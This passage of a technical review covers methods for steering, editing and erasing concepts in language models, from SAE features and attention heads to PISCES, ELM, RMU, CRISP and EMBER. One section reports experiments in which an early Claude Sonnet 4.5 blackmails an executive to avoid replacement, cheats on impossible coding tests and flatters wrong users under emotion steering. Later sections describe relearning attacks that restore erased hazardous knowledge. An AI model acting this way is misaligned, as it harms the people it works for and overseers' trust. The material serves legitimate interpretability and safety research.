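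The SAE feature raised every angry word by far the most, but it raised "anger" itself five times as much as the synonyms and twenty times as much as the related words. Its strong effect on "anger" is unsurprising, since the researchers had identified the feature by its ability to make the model repeat that word. Steering spread its effect more evenly and raised the related words most. If a change of meaning should raise the whole family of words together, steering fits that description better.

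The comparison doesn't control for the strength of the edits. A weaker SAE edit might have given results closer to the neuron edit's, and a stronger neuron edit might have raised the synonyms' probabilities further. All the figures come from one prompt and one emotion, with four words per group except the "anger" group, which has one. The published probability for the unrelated words is also exactly the same for neuron editing and the SAE feature, $9.14 \times 10^{-7}$, which may be a copying error. So the claim is plausible for this example, but much weaker as a general statement about neurons and features.

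### Do the methods act on the same neurons?

Han and colleagues then asked which neurons each method relies on. For the two direct methods, they calculated how much each neuron would have to change to produce the same effect on the stream:

$$\Delta n = \frac{W^{+}\,\Delta h}{n}$$

$\Delta h$ is the change to the stream, and $W^{+}$, the pseudo-inverse of the MLP's second matrix, translates that change back into neurons. The division by the current activations $n$ is done neuron by neuron. For fine-tuning, they ranked neurons by the relative change in their columns of $W$. They gave every method a list as long as the one from neuron editing.

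In layer 30 of Llama, the SAE and steering lists shared 66.39% of their neurons, and the neuron editing and fine-tuning lists shared 6.09%. Lists from a direct and an indirect method always shared less than 3%. The researchers take this as support for grouping the methods into direct and indirect.

Much of the 66% overlap may come from the formula itself. Because it divides by $n$, a neuron with almost no activation gets a very large ratio whatever the direction of the change, so such neurons tend to appear on both lists. If the activations and two unrelated changes all followed independent normal distributions around zero, the neurons with the highest ratios would still overlap by about 29%, or by 59% if the ranking ignored plus and minus signs. Real activations aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide. But the measured overlap also stayed between 65% and 68%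 for every emotion, layer and model where the researchers could calculate it, as one would expect if much of it came from the formula. Comparing a steering vector with a random one would show how much does.

The 6% for the indirect methods is low but probably above chance, because two random lists of 450 from this layer's 14,336 neurons would share about 3%.

### Turning attention heads up and down

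None of these four methods changes the attention part of the model. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, looked for concepts there. They compare what each attention head $h$ in layer $l$ adds to the stream, $a_{l,h}(p)$, with a vector $v_c$ for the concept, and average the cosine similarity over a set $D$ of prompts that express it:

$$\text{score}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \cos\big(a_{l,h}(p),\, v_c\big)$$

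The heads with the highest scores form the concept's module. To strengthen or weaken the concept, the researchers multiply the output of those heads by a single number $s$. Multiplying some of the model's weights by $s$ has the same effect, so an engineer could make the change permanent.

For Gemma-2-2B-IT, the vectors for "dog", "San Francisco", "yelling" and "French" came from SAE features. For each vector, five of the model's 208 heads stood out clearly. The heads for "French" were all in the later layers. With $s = -1$, the share of French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering with the SAE feature itself lowered the share to 3.98% at best, after a search for the right strength.

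Language is easy to measure, but for the other three concepts the evidence consists of sample outputs. Turning up a module made the model repeat the concept. When asked for five cities in California, it described San Francisco four times. This required $s = 10{,}000$, which probably outweighs almost everything else in the stream, much like the extreme settings that Han and colleagues use to identify a feature. With $s = -1$, the model's list of Californian cities included New York City, London and Chicago. Su and colleagues suspect that the feature represents more than San Francisco, which would mean that flaws in the vector used to find a module carry over to the module.

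### Steering as a change of weights

The distinction between editing weights and writing into the stream is partly a matter of notation. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both as changes to one linear step inside the model:

$$h_{i+1} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h_i + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Fine-tuning can change both the matrix $W$ and the bias $b$, a constant vector added at the end. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters, changes $W$ by adding a product of two small matrices. A steering vector is a change to $b$. A change to $b$ is the same for every input, while the effect of a change to $W$ depends on $h_i$. The SAE edit raises a feature from $c_k$ to $C$, which adds $(C - c_k)$ times the feature's direction, apart from reconstruction error. It is therefore a steering vector whose length depends on how much of the feature is already present.

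Xu and colleagues measure how an edit changes preference and utility, using pairs of answers that differ in the concept, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. Preference is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and utility is the log-odds that the model produces either answer. Suppose the model assigns 0.3 to the positive review and 0.1 to the negative one. Preference is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ and utility is $\ln(0.4/0.6) \approx -0.4$. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.09 and 0.01, preference doubles to 2.2, but utility falls to $-2.2$.

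In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, all three forms of edit produced similar curves. Preference rose in proportion to the edit's strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest with almost no edit and fell in both directions. The researchers suggest that a strong edit pushes the stream out of the region it occupied in training, so later layers cannot process it properly. Utility is a narrow measure, though, because a good review that matches neither prepared answer lowers the score.

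These curves make a single success rate per method hard to interpret. Fine-tuning's poor result in the emotion experiments may reflect weak training or a badly chosen strength. Han and colleagues say their simple training data may partly explain it. A fairer comparison would plot emotional intensity against text quality for each method over a range of strengths.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn a steering vector into weight changes that differ from one component to the next. For each attention head and MLP neuron $i$, they calculate $g_i$, the cosine similarity between the steering vector $v$ and the component's average output, which is nearly the same score that Su and colleagues use. They then change the component's output matrix $W_i$ by

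$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v\,\hat k_i^{\top}, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^{\top} v}{\lVert W_i^{\top} v\rVert}, \qquad \lambda_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\alpha,\, 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, and $\rho$ and $\alpha$ control how many components change and by how much. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.4$, a component with $g_i = 0.5$ gets $\lambda_i = 1$, one with $g_i = -0.35$ gets $-0.5$, and one with $g_i = 0.1$ stays as it was.

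Like ROME, this adds a matrix of rank one, but the key doesn't represent a subject. Substituting $\hat k_i$ gives

$$W_i + \Delta W_i = \left(I + \frac{\lambda_i}{\lVert W_i^{\top}\hat v\rVert}\,\hat v\hat v^{\top}\right)W_i$$

so the edit rescales whatever the component already writes along $v$ and leaves the rest of its output alone. A component that writes nothing in that direction for a given input also adds nothing after the edit, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere.

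Sun and colleagues tested this on refusing harmful requests, preferring true answers and shortening the model's reasoning, with two models for each. At equal performance on other tasks, it beat the best of three steering methods by an average of 17.2% on refusal, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shorter reasoning. On Mistral-7B, one steering method did about as well at refusals. The edits for refusal and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, but those for shorter reasoning changed MLP neurons across many layers. The main experiments don't include emotions, so they don't show whether anger depends on a few heads or on more widely spread components.

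### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The largest study of steering with emotions, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), covers much more than the tone of the model's text. The researchers made vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed the directions in which the model's activations varied most during emotionally neutral conversations.

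Stories that leave out the emotion words still contain other words that usually appear with them. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied the same recipe to fixed word vectors, which ignore context and word order. On similar stories about 12 emotions, this identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. A story's vocabulary therefore reveals much of its emotion, so an emotion vector could partly represent that vocabulary.

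Other tests are harder to explain this way. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from someone who feels great after taking Tylenol and wants more, and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active at the dangerous dose. Early layers showed no clear difference and mostly reflected the emotional tone of individual words, which fits the suggestion that steering at layer 5 of Llama works through vocabulary.

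Steering also changed behaviour that has no obvious connection with emotional language. In one test, the model played an AI assistant that learned from company emails that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The researchers didn't use the final version because it too often recognised the scenario as a test. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the stream's typical length raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. Subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the increases weren't just an effect of disturbing the model.

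Anger had a less regular effect. Blackmail peaked at a strength of about 2.5% and then declined, because at higher strengths the model no longer used the affair as leverage. At 10%, it revealed the affair to the whole company in a furious message. A researcher who counted only blackmail would wrongly conclude that strong anger made the model safer.

Adding the "loving", "happy" or "calm" vector also had a side effect, making the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong. When a user believed their paintings predicted the future, the model with the "loving" vector added told them this was a gift. Subtracting these vectors reduced such flattery but made the model harsher.

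The researchers also used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As they increased the strength of the "desperate" vector from −10% to +10%, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. In an example at +5%, the model cheated, but its reasoning showed no visible sign of desperation. GPT-4's ratings of the text's emotional intensity would probably have changed little or not at all with that edit.

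## Erasing "Harry Potter", "golf" and "uranium" from the weights

A steering vector can stop a model from writing about guns, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the vector. Erasure is meant to remove the knowledge itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed an erasure method called PISCES (Precise In-parameter Suppression for Concept EraSure) and compared it with four others.

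### The trouble with deleting facts

There is no complete list of the facts that make up a concept, and those facts don't share a subject. "Tiger Woods won the Masters" is a fact about golf, but its subject is a person. To erase golf with ROME or MEMIT, an engineer would need keys for players, courses, clubs and rules, and every extra edit would add to the side effects.

Two answers from Gemma-2-2B show both problems. After MEMIT edits meant to erase Harry Potter, the model still identified Lucius as Draco Malfoy's father. After MEMIT edits meant to erase the Republic of Ireland, it answered a question about an Irish rock band with a row of commas and a repeated string of syllables.

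### How PISCES rewrites the vectors

PISCES changes the second matrix of the MLP layers. Each neuron $i$ has its own column in that matrix, a vector $v_i$, and the layer adds up these vectors in proportion to the neurons' activations $a_i$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Gemma-2-2B has about 240,000 such vectors. One vector often contributes to several unrelated concepts, so deleting it to erase golf would also affect the others. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split each vector into features and changes only the features that belong to the concept.

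The researchers chose these features by the words they promote. For the culture of Greece, they started with "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" and automatically added similar tokens, such as "Athenian". They then multiplied each feature by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into word scores, to list the words that the feature makes more or less likely. They kept a feature whose list contained only "Greek", "Greeks", "Greece" and their translations, but rejected one that mixed "Greece" with "Italians", "Egyptians" and "Tajikistan". They also dropped features whose removal clearly lowered the model's general knowledge.

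Next, PISCES selects the vectors to edit. If $m_f^i$ is the strength of feature $f$ in vector $v_i$, and $\hat m_f$ is its highest strength in any vector, PISCES edits the vectors for which

$$m_f^i \ge \tau\,\hat m_f$$

The threshold $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. If the highest strength is 10 and $\tau$ is 0.4, PISCES edits every vector in which the feature has a strength of at least 4.

Setting $\tau$ to zero would erase more of the concept, but it would also do more harm. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the vector it reconstructs, so each reconstructed vector differs slightly from the original in ways unrelated to the concept. Over many thousands of vectors, these errors add up, and the model loses other knowledge and writes less coherently. The errors may be larger here than in ordinary use, because the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the output of a whole MLP layer. Gur-Arieh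 and colleagues reason that this output is a sum of the vectors, so the same features should apply to both. That is plausible, but an autoencoder that reconstructs the sums well could still do worse on individual vectors.

Finally, PISCES sets the chosen features to $-\mu\,\hat m_f$ and rebuilds the vector. In the experiments, $\mu$ ranged from 4 to 50. With $\mu = 4$, strengths of 10, 7 and 4 in the example would all become −40. The edited vector therefore doesn't just lose the concept. Whenever its neuron is active, it pushes the model away from the concept's words. (Some neurons are mostly negative on text about the concept, which reverses their effect, so PISCES reverses the edit for them.)

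For one concept in Gemma, the whole PISCES procedure takes about a fifth of the computation that ELM needs. Further concepts take very little computation because PISCES can reuse the word lists. This estimate excludes training the autoencoders, which takes a lot of computation, but both models in the experiments already had public ones.

### Five methods on eleven concepts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, one at a time, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, both in versions trained to follow instructions. The concepts were Harry Potter, golf, baseball, uranium, Ancient Rome, the culture of Greece, the Republic of Ireland, gambling, cannabis, guns and pornography. The other four methods work as follows:

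- MEMIT rewrites facts from the concept's Wikipedia article with the formula it uses for ordinary edits.
- AlphaEdit makes similar edits but looks for a change $\Delta$ with $\Delta K_0 \approx 0$, where $K_0$ contains the keys of knowledge to preserve. Those keys then return almost the same values as before.
- RMU, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), fine-tunes a few neighbouring layers. Text about the concept should produce internal vectors that point in a fixed random direction, while other text should produce the usual ones.
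- ELM trains a small low-rank addition to the weights so that the model writes about the concept as a novice would.

For each concept, the researchers tried 100 settings per method and chose the best using separate validation questions. They then asked the edited model 50 open questions about the concept and others about similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. They measured general knowledge with MMLU and coherence with 50 everyday tasks. For the relearning test, they trained the edited model on text about the concept, after removing sentences that contained answers to the test questions. If the model can answer those questions again after this training, it probably still had much of the knowledge. All figures below are percentages of the unedited model's score.

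| Model and method | Concept (lower is better) | Similar topics | General knowledge | Coherence | Concept after relearning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemma: AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 76.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemma: ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma: RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemma: PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
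| Llama: MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 100.8 |
| Llama: AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 102.3 |
| Llama: ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 103.1 |
| Llama: RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama: PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.4 |

PISCES removed barely more of the concept than the closest competing methods, leading ELM in Gemma and RMU in Llama by less than one percentage point, well within the margins of error. In Gemma, its clearest advantage over ELM was on similar topics. In Llama, RMU did almost as well on everything except relearning, where the model returned to 93.2% of its original accuracy after RMU and 65.4% after PISCES. Even with PISCES, the model regained more than half of what had been erased.

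In Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES did, but it damaged the model. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) reports that the unedited model answers 54.2% of MMLU questions correctly. If the unedited model scores the same here, MEMIT's relative score of 56.9% means that the edited model got about 31% right, when guessing gives 25%. A model this damaged may just be bad at learning from new text. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Models that had kept their general abilities after RMU regained 27 percentage points on hazardous questions, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little.

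The score that a perfect erasure would get on the relearning test is also unknown, because the researchers didn't test a model that had never known anything about golf. Such a model would learn something from the training text and might then guess some of the answers.

### Why golf went well and uranium badly

In Gemma, PISCES left only 3.8% of the original accuracy on golf but 36.8% on uranium. The nine features for golf were all clearly specific to golf. The seven features for uranium instead represented "nuclear", with words such as "nukes", "radioactive" and "isotope", so they probably miss much of what the model knows about uranium as a metal. They also affect other nuclear topics, so the search for good settings may have favoured a weak edit, which would be consistent with the 91.8% accuracy that remained on similar topics.

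Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that PISCES depends on having features that match the concept. Across the eleven concepts, the correlation between this match and the remaining accuracy was −0.72, but that result depends on uranium and pornography, the two concepts for which no feature matched. Without them, the correlation is weakly positive, at about 0.26. PISCES erased Ancient Rome best, with a remaining accuracy of 2.7%, although only half of that concept's features matched. A complete mismatch seems to be a problem, but the data don't show that a better match improves erasure among the other concepts.

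Erasing a concept that has many features risks damaging other knowledge. Guns had seventeen clear features, and PISCES reduced the model's accuracy on guns to 8% of its original level, but accuracy also fell to 64.5% on similar topics and 84.9% on general knowledge.

After relearning, golf returned to 76.9% of its original accuracy and uranium to only 42.1%, so the erasure that had looked more successful lasted less well. Golf gained 73 points and uranium 5, but *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that such gains are hard to compare when the starting accuracies differ. That paper compares models with nearly identical accuracy before relearning, and its method, MCU, which focuses on the minor components of the model's internal vectors, still led to lower accuracy afterwards on both datasets. For golf and uranium, the final scores are the better comparison,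 and they also show that uranium's erasure lasted better.

### Recognising an answer without producing it

After PISCES erased golf from Gemma, the model was asked to name the area of a golf course that contains the cup. It described a pool table and answered "pocket". After PISCES erased cannabis, the model named the main psychoactive compound in "cannibal". The model seems to have trouble using the concept's name at all, which is different from lacking the facts.

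Multiple-choice questions can help separate these possibilities, since the model only has to choose the right answer, without writing "golf". Suslik, Shafran and Geva, two of whom had also worked on PISCES, used such questions to retest the method on eight of the original concepts, including golf and uranium. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

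| Method | Gemma, multiple choice | Gemma, open | Llama, multiple choice | Llama, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 74.2 | 62.0 | 86.2 | 74.5 |
| PISCES | 60.5 | 6.5 | 51.5 | 5.3 |
| RMU | 43.2 | 8.2 | 25.2 | 4.8 |
| CRISP | 28.7 | 2.5 | 38.3 | 5.5 |

On open questions, PISCES left about a tenth of Gemma's original accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, it left 72% of Gemma's original advantage over guessing and 43% of Llama's, even with settings that the researchers had chosen for multiple choice. With settings chosen for open questions, the multiple-choice scores rose to 66.8% and 76.0%.

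Suslik and colleagues explain that PISCES is designed to suppress what the model writes. It selects features by the words they promote and then makes those words less likely, so a model may still be able to identify the right answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured what was left of a concept using only open-ended questions, so they overestimated how much PISCES had removed.

### Making the model write like a novice

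ELM defines its goal entirely in terms of what the model writes. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use the model itself to judge whether a text shows expertise. They compare the probability of a text after an introduction such as "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons" with its probability after one that mentions a novice. They then train the model towards

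$$P_{\mathrm{erased}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a technical term has a probability of 0.4 after the expert introduction and 0.1 after the novice one. With $\eta = 1$, its new probability is a quarter of the old one, before rescaling so that all probabilities add up to 1. Further terms in the training objective preserve the model's behaviour on other text and, in smaller models, its fluency.

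Gandikota and colleagues wanted an erased model to lack the target knowledge, keep its other abilities, write fluently when someone mentions the concept, and resist attacks. In Llama-2-7B Chat, ELM lowered accuracy on four-option questions about Harry Potter from 66.4% to 38.3%, while RMU lowered it to 51.0%. ELM also worked on larger models than those used for PISCES. In Llama-3-70B, it lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 82.4% to 33.7%. The researchers acknowledge that ELM does some harm to neighbouring concepts.

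ELM withstood a 5,000-step search for prompts that would make the model reveal hazardous knowledge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise found that adversarial prompts had almost no effect on ELM, RMU or PISCES. But further training after ELM brought back 85% to 103% of the original accuracy. A model can thus learn to answer any prompt like a novice and still hold knowledge that a little training restores.

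The ranking of ELM and RMU also depends on who ran the comparison. On hazardous biology questions, Gandikota and colleagues lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 33.3% with ELM and 49.4% with RMU. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) got 41.4% with ELM and 34.5% with RMU on the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B. Both methods have several settings that strongly affect the result, so small differences between published scores are weak evidence of which method is better.

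### Features against neurons

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU as too indiscriminate because it moves the model's whole internal vector, whatever features it contains. The argument for editing features is that they overlap less than neurons do. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on facts in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Features were mostly active on the facts they belonged to, while neurons also responded to unrelated ones. Removing a single feature from the residual stream lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of removing a neuron. This comparison gives features an advantage, because the residual stream contains the contributions of all earlier layers, while a neuron belongs to only one layer.

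They then taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and erased them by editing either neurons or features. To edit neurons, they set whole columns of the second MLP matrix to zero. To edit features, they used a new method, FeatureErase, which sets only selected weights within those columns to zero. After the feature edits, the models failed on about 70% of rephrased questions about the private facts and answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly. After the neuron edits, these figures were 25% and 20%.

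The neuron edits badly damaged the models, which scored only 20% on unrelated questions afterward, and the feature edits also caused a substantial loss. Chen and colleagues didn't compare edits that changed equal numbers of weights. The feature edits may therefore have done better on unrelated questions partly because they made smaller changes, although size alone wouldn't explain why they also erased more.

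Unlike PISCES, the CRISP method of Ashuach and colleagues chooses features that are much more active on the unwanted text (for example, specialist virology) than on related harmless text (general biology). It then fine-tunes the model to suppress these features on the unwanted text. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. CRISP also did much better than PISCES on the multiple-choice questions above, perhaps because it chooses features by the input that activates them rather than by their effect on the output.

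### How a removed concept comes back

Using features to erase a concept doesn't by itself make the erasure permanent. In a larger experiment with 18 concepts, Suslik and colleagues again trained erased models on related text that didn't contain the answers. This training raised Llama's multiple-choice accuracy from 37% to 76% when CRISP had done the erasing, and from 23% to 70% when RMU had. The unedited model had scored 84%.

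One possible explanation is that other parts of the model take over. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small models to mark names of people, places and organisations in a text, then removed the half of the neurons most associated with place names. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the F1 score for all names fell from 0.94 to 0.03. After two more passes through the training data, it recovered to 0.92. The concept had moved towards earlier layers, often to neurons that had responded to something similar. One neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" now also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

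Lo and colleagues retrained the models on the original labelled examples, so the models could have learned the task again. Their result shows that a network can rebuild a concept elsewhere, but it doesn't show that any of the old knowledge survived. The removed neurons weren't always the most important ones. In DistilGPT2, removing them lowered the F1 score only from 0.43 to 0.39, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.44 to 0.22.

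PISCES may leave some knowledge of a concept in the model. It doesn't change the attention weights, which may also store knowledge, and it can't remove anything the autoencoder hasn't captured as a feature. Its word lists are less reliable in early layers, so it may miss relevant features there. Golf also has no known set of weights to edit, unlike the records planted in LACUNA.

### Editing the words' starting vectors

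PISCES also doesn't edit the token embeddings, which are the vectors that tokens start with before the first layer. The embedding for "Hogwarts" already contains some knowledge of Harry Potter, and since every layer only adds to the residual stream, that knowledge is in the model before any edited MLP acts. Suslik and colleagues therefore developed EMBER, which edits the embeddings and can be combined with other methods.

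EMBER takes the tokens that occur in text about the concept and in ordinary text, and breaks their vectors down into shared features. One feature might be common to "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Voldemort". A language model checks which features belong to the concept, and EMBER subtracts them from the starting vector $e_t$ of each affected token:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

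Here $F$ is the set of the concept's features, $z_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $Y_{i,t}$ is its strength in token $t$. With $\delta = 1$, EMBER removes exactly the part it has identified. But erasure improved rapidly until $\delta$ reached about 50, so the best edits again went far beyond removal and reversed the concept's direction.

The direction of the edit matters. In Llama, EMBER alone lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 84.4% to 45.8%, while random noise added to the same tokens, with its strength tuned the same way, lowered it only to 76.9%.

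Adding EMBER to existing methods made relearning less effective. In Llama, accuracy after relearning fell from 70% to 47% for RMU and from 76% to 52% for CRISP. In Gemma, it fell from 56% to 47% for RMU and from 55% to 42% for CRISP. The lowest score in Llama was 35%, 10 points above guessing, and came from combining EMBER with a new method that finds and removes features in the MLP layers without fine-tuning. Accuracy on general knowledge fell from 65.0% to 60.4%, and on similar topics from 92.4% to 76.4%, so the more durable erasure also damaged other knowledge, though the model kept most of it.

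EMBER changes at most 174 tokens per concept. After an edit to erase Harry Potter, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry, but its response to a question about the main character in Harry Potter was a request for more context. Erasing a concept did more damage to the model's handling of words closely tied to it. After Suslik and colleagues erased Valentine's Day from Llama, it could still describe the scent of a rose, but its response to a request for a romantic film became a repetitive loop.

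The edits cover only English tokens, so a question in another language might still reach the concept. Gemma normally uses the same matrix to read tokens and to choose its output, but EMBER edits only the copy used for reading. Someone with access to the weights could therefore restore the original vectors from the other copy without retraining.

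## Damage to related concepts when one is removed

Erasing a concept often harms related knowledge. When PISCES erased guns from Gemma-2-2B, accuracy on similar topics fell by about a third. Researchers usually give two explanations. One is that concepts share directions in the model's internal vectors, so changing one concept also changes others. A ROME edit, for example, also affects keys that overlap with the edited one. The other is that a single neuron serves several concepts, so changing it to edit one disturbs the rest.

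If concepts that share parts of the model are related in meaning, erasing golf will mostly harm concepts like baseball, and engineers can find the damage by testing similar topics. If the model represents unrelated concepts with the same parts, the damage could affect any topic.

### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

For several years most researchers thought that unrelated concepts shared neurons. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron had turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons because those concepts hardly interfere with each other. This view helped make sparse autoencoders popular.

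In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These estimates are preliminary and depend on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. Many apparent mixtures had grown step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

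Switching off neurons of this kind could still cause damage, but mainly to related concepts. Cammarata also trained image models of different sizes and found that a small one may have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars. Switching off the small model's neuron to erase one kind of car would also damage its concepts of the others.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in November, studied what neurons add to a model's output rather than what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but a neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts at different times. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the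 Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Although this neuron has a single, clear function, disabling it to remove the program might also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and each change could disturb another concept.

Other results support the revised view of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) had already found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

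Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the companion paper's sparsity figures come from one model. In tests of 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons overall. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

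Removing one concept may damage related ones because they share neurons or because they share directions in the residual stream, and either explanation can hold without the other. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to squeeze extra features into nearly perpendicular directions of the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not into MLP neurons, because doing it everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, removing a concept can still damage others through shared directions in the residual stream, even when they share no MLP neurons.

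### Six models with biology more or less separate

Most of this dispute concerns how models represent concepts before anyone edits them. To test whether shared representations cause damage, researchers need models whose concepts share representations to different degrees. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six such models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. They divided the articles into biology (about 3.7% of the text), neighboring fields (medicine, chemistry and earth science) and everything else.

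They separated biology with a training method called selective gradient masking. In each of the 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Biology articles trained only these reserved parts. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual. The six models used this method for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training.

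To check the result, Wybitul and colleagues took 1,024 passages from each group and averaged the model's final-layer vectors over each passage, which gave one cloud of points per group. By all three measures of the distance between clouds, biology moved away from the other groups as the share of masked training increased, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%. One of the measures compares the spread within each cloud with the gap between clouds. Neighboring fields also moved away, but only a quarter to a third as far as biology. The researchers suspect this happened because articles on medicine and chemistry contain a good deal of unlabeled biology.

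They then made each model unlearn biology in three ways. Weighted gradient ascent, or WGA, minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(\theta;\ \text{other text}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}_w(\theta;\ \text{biology})$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the model's average prediction loss with weights $\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of forgetting. The subscript $w$ means that biology tokens count for more if the model predicts them confidently. Weight divergence regularization, or WDR, trains on the other text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. The third method was RMU, which scrambles the model's internal vectors for the unwanted text.

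The researchers compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about a third. The table shows how much more performance the most entangled model lost outside biology than the most separated ones did.

| Method | Loss on everything else | Loss on neighboring fields |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
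| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error ranges | Same order of models, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

The results for WGA are the most convincing, because the models fell into the same two groups as in the measurements of separation. RMU did so little harm in any model that its factor of four amounts to a very small difference, and the model with 20% masked training did about as well as the most separated ones. WDR may benefit less from a clean boundary because it never uses biology text and makes the model forget by moving the weights in general.

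None of the three methods trained on text from the neighboring fields, so nothing protected that knowledge during unlearning. WGA's result in those fields is therefore more useful to an engineer, who can rarely list every topic that needs protection.

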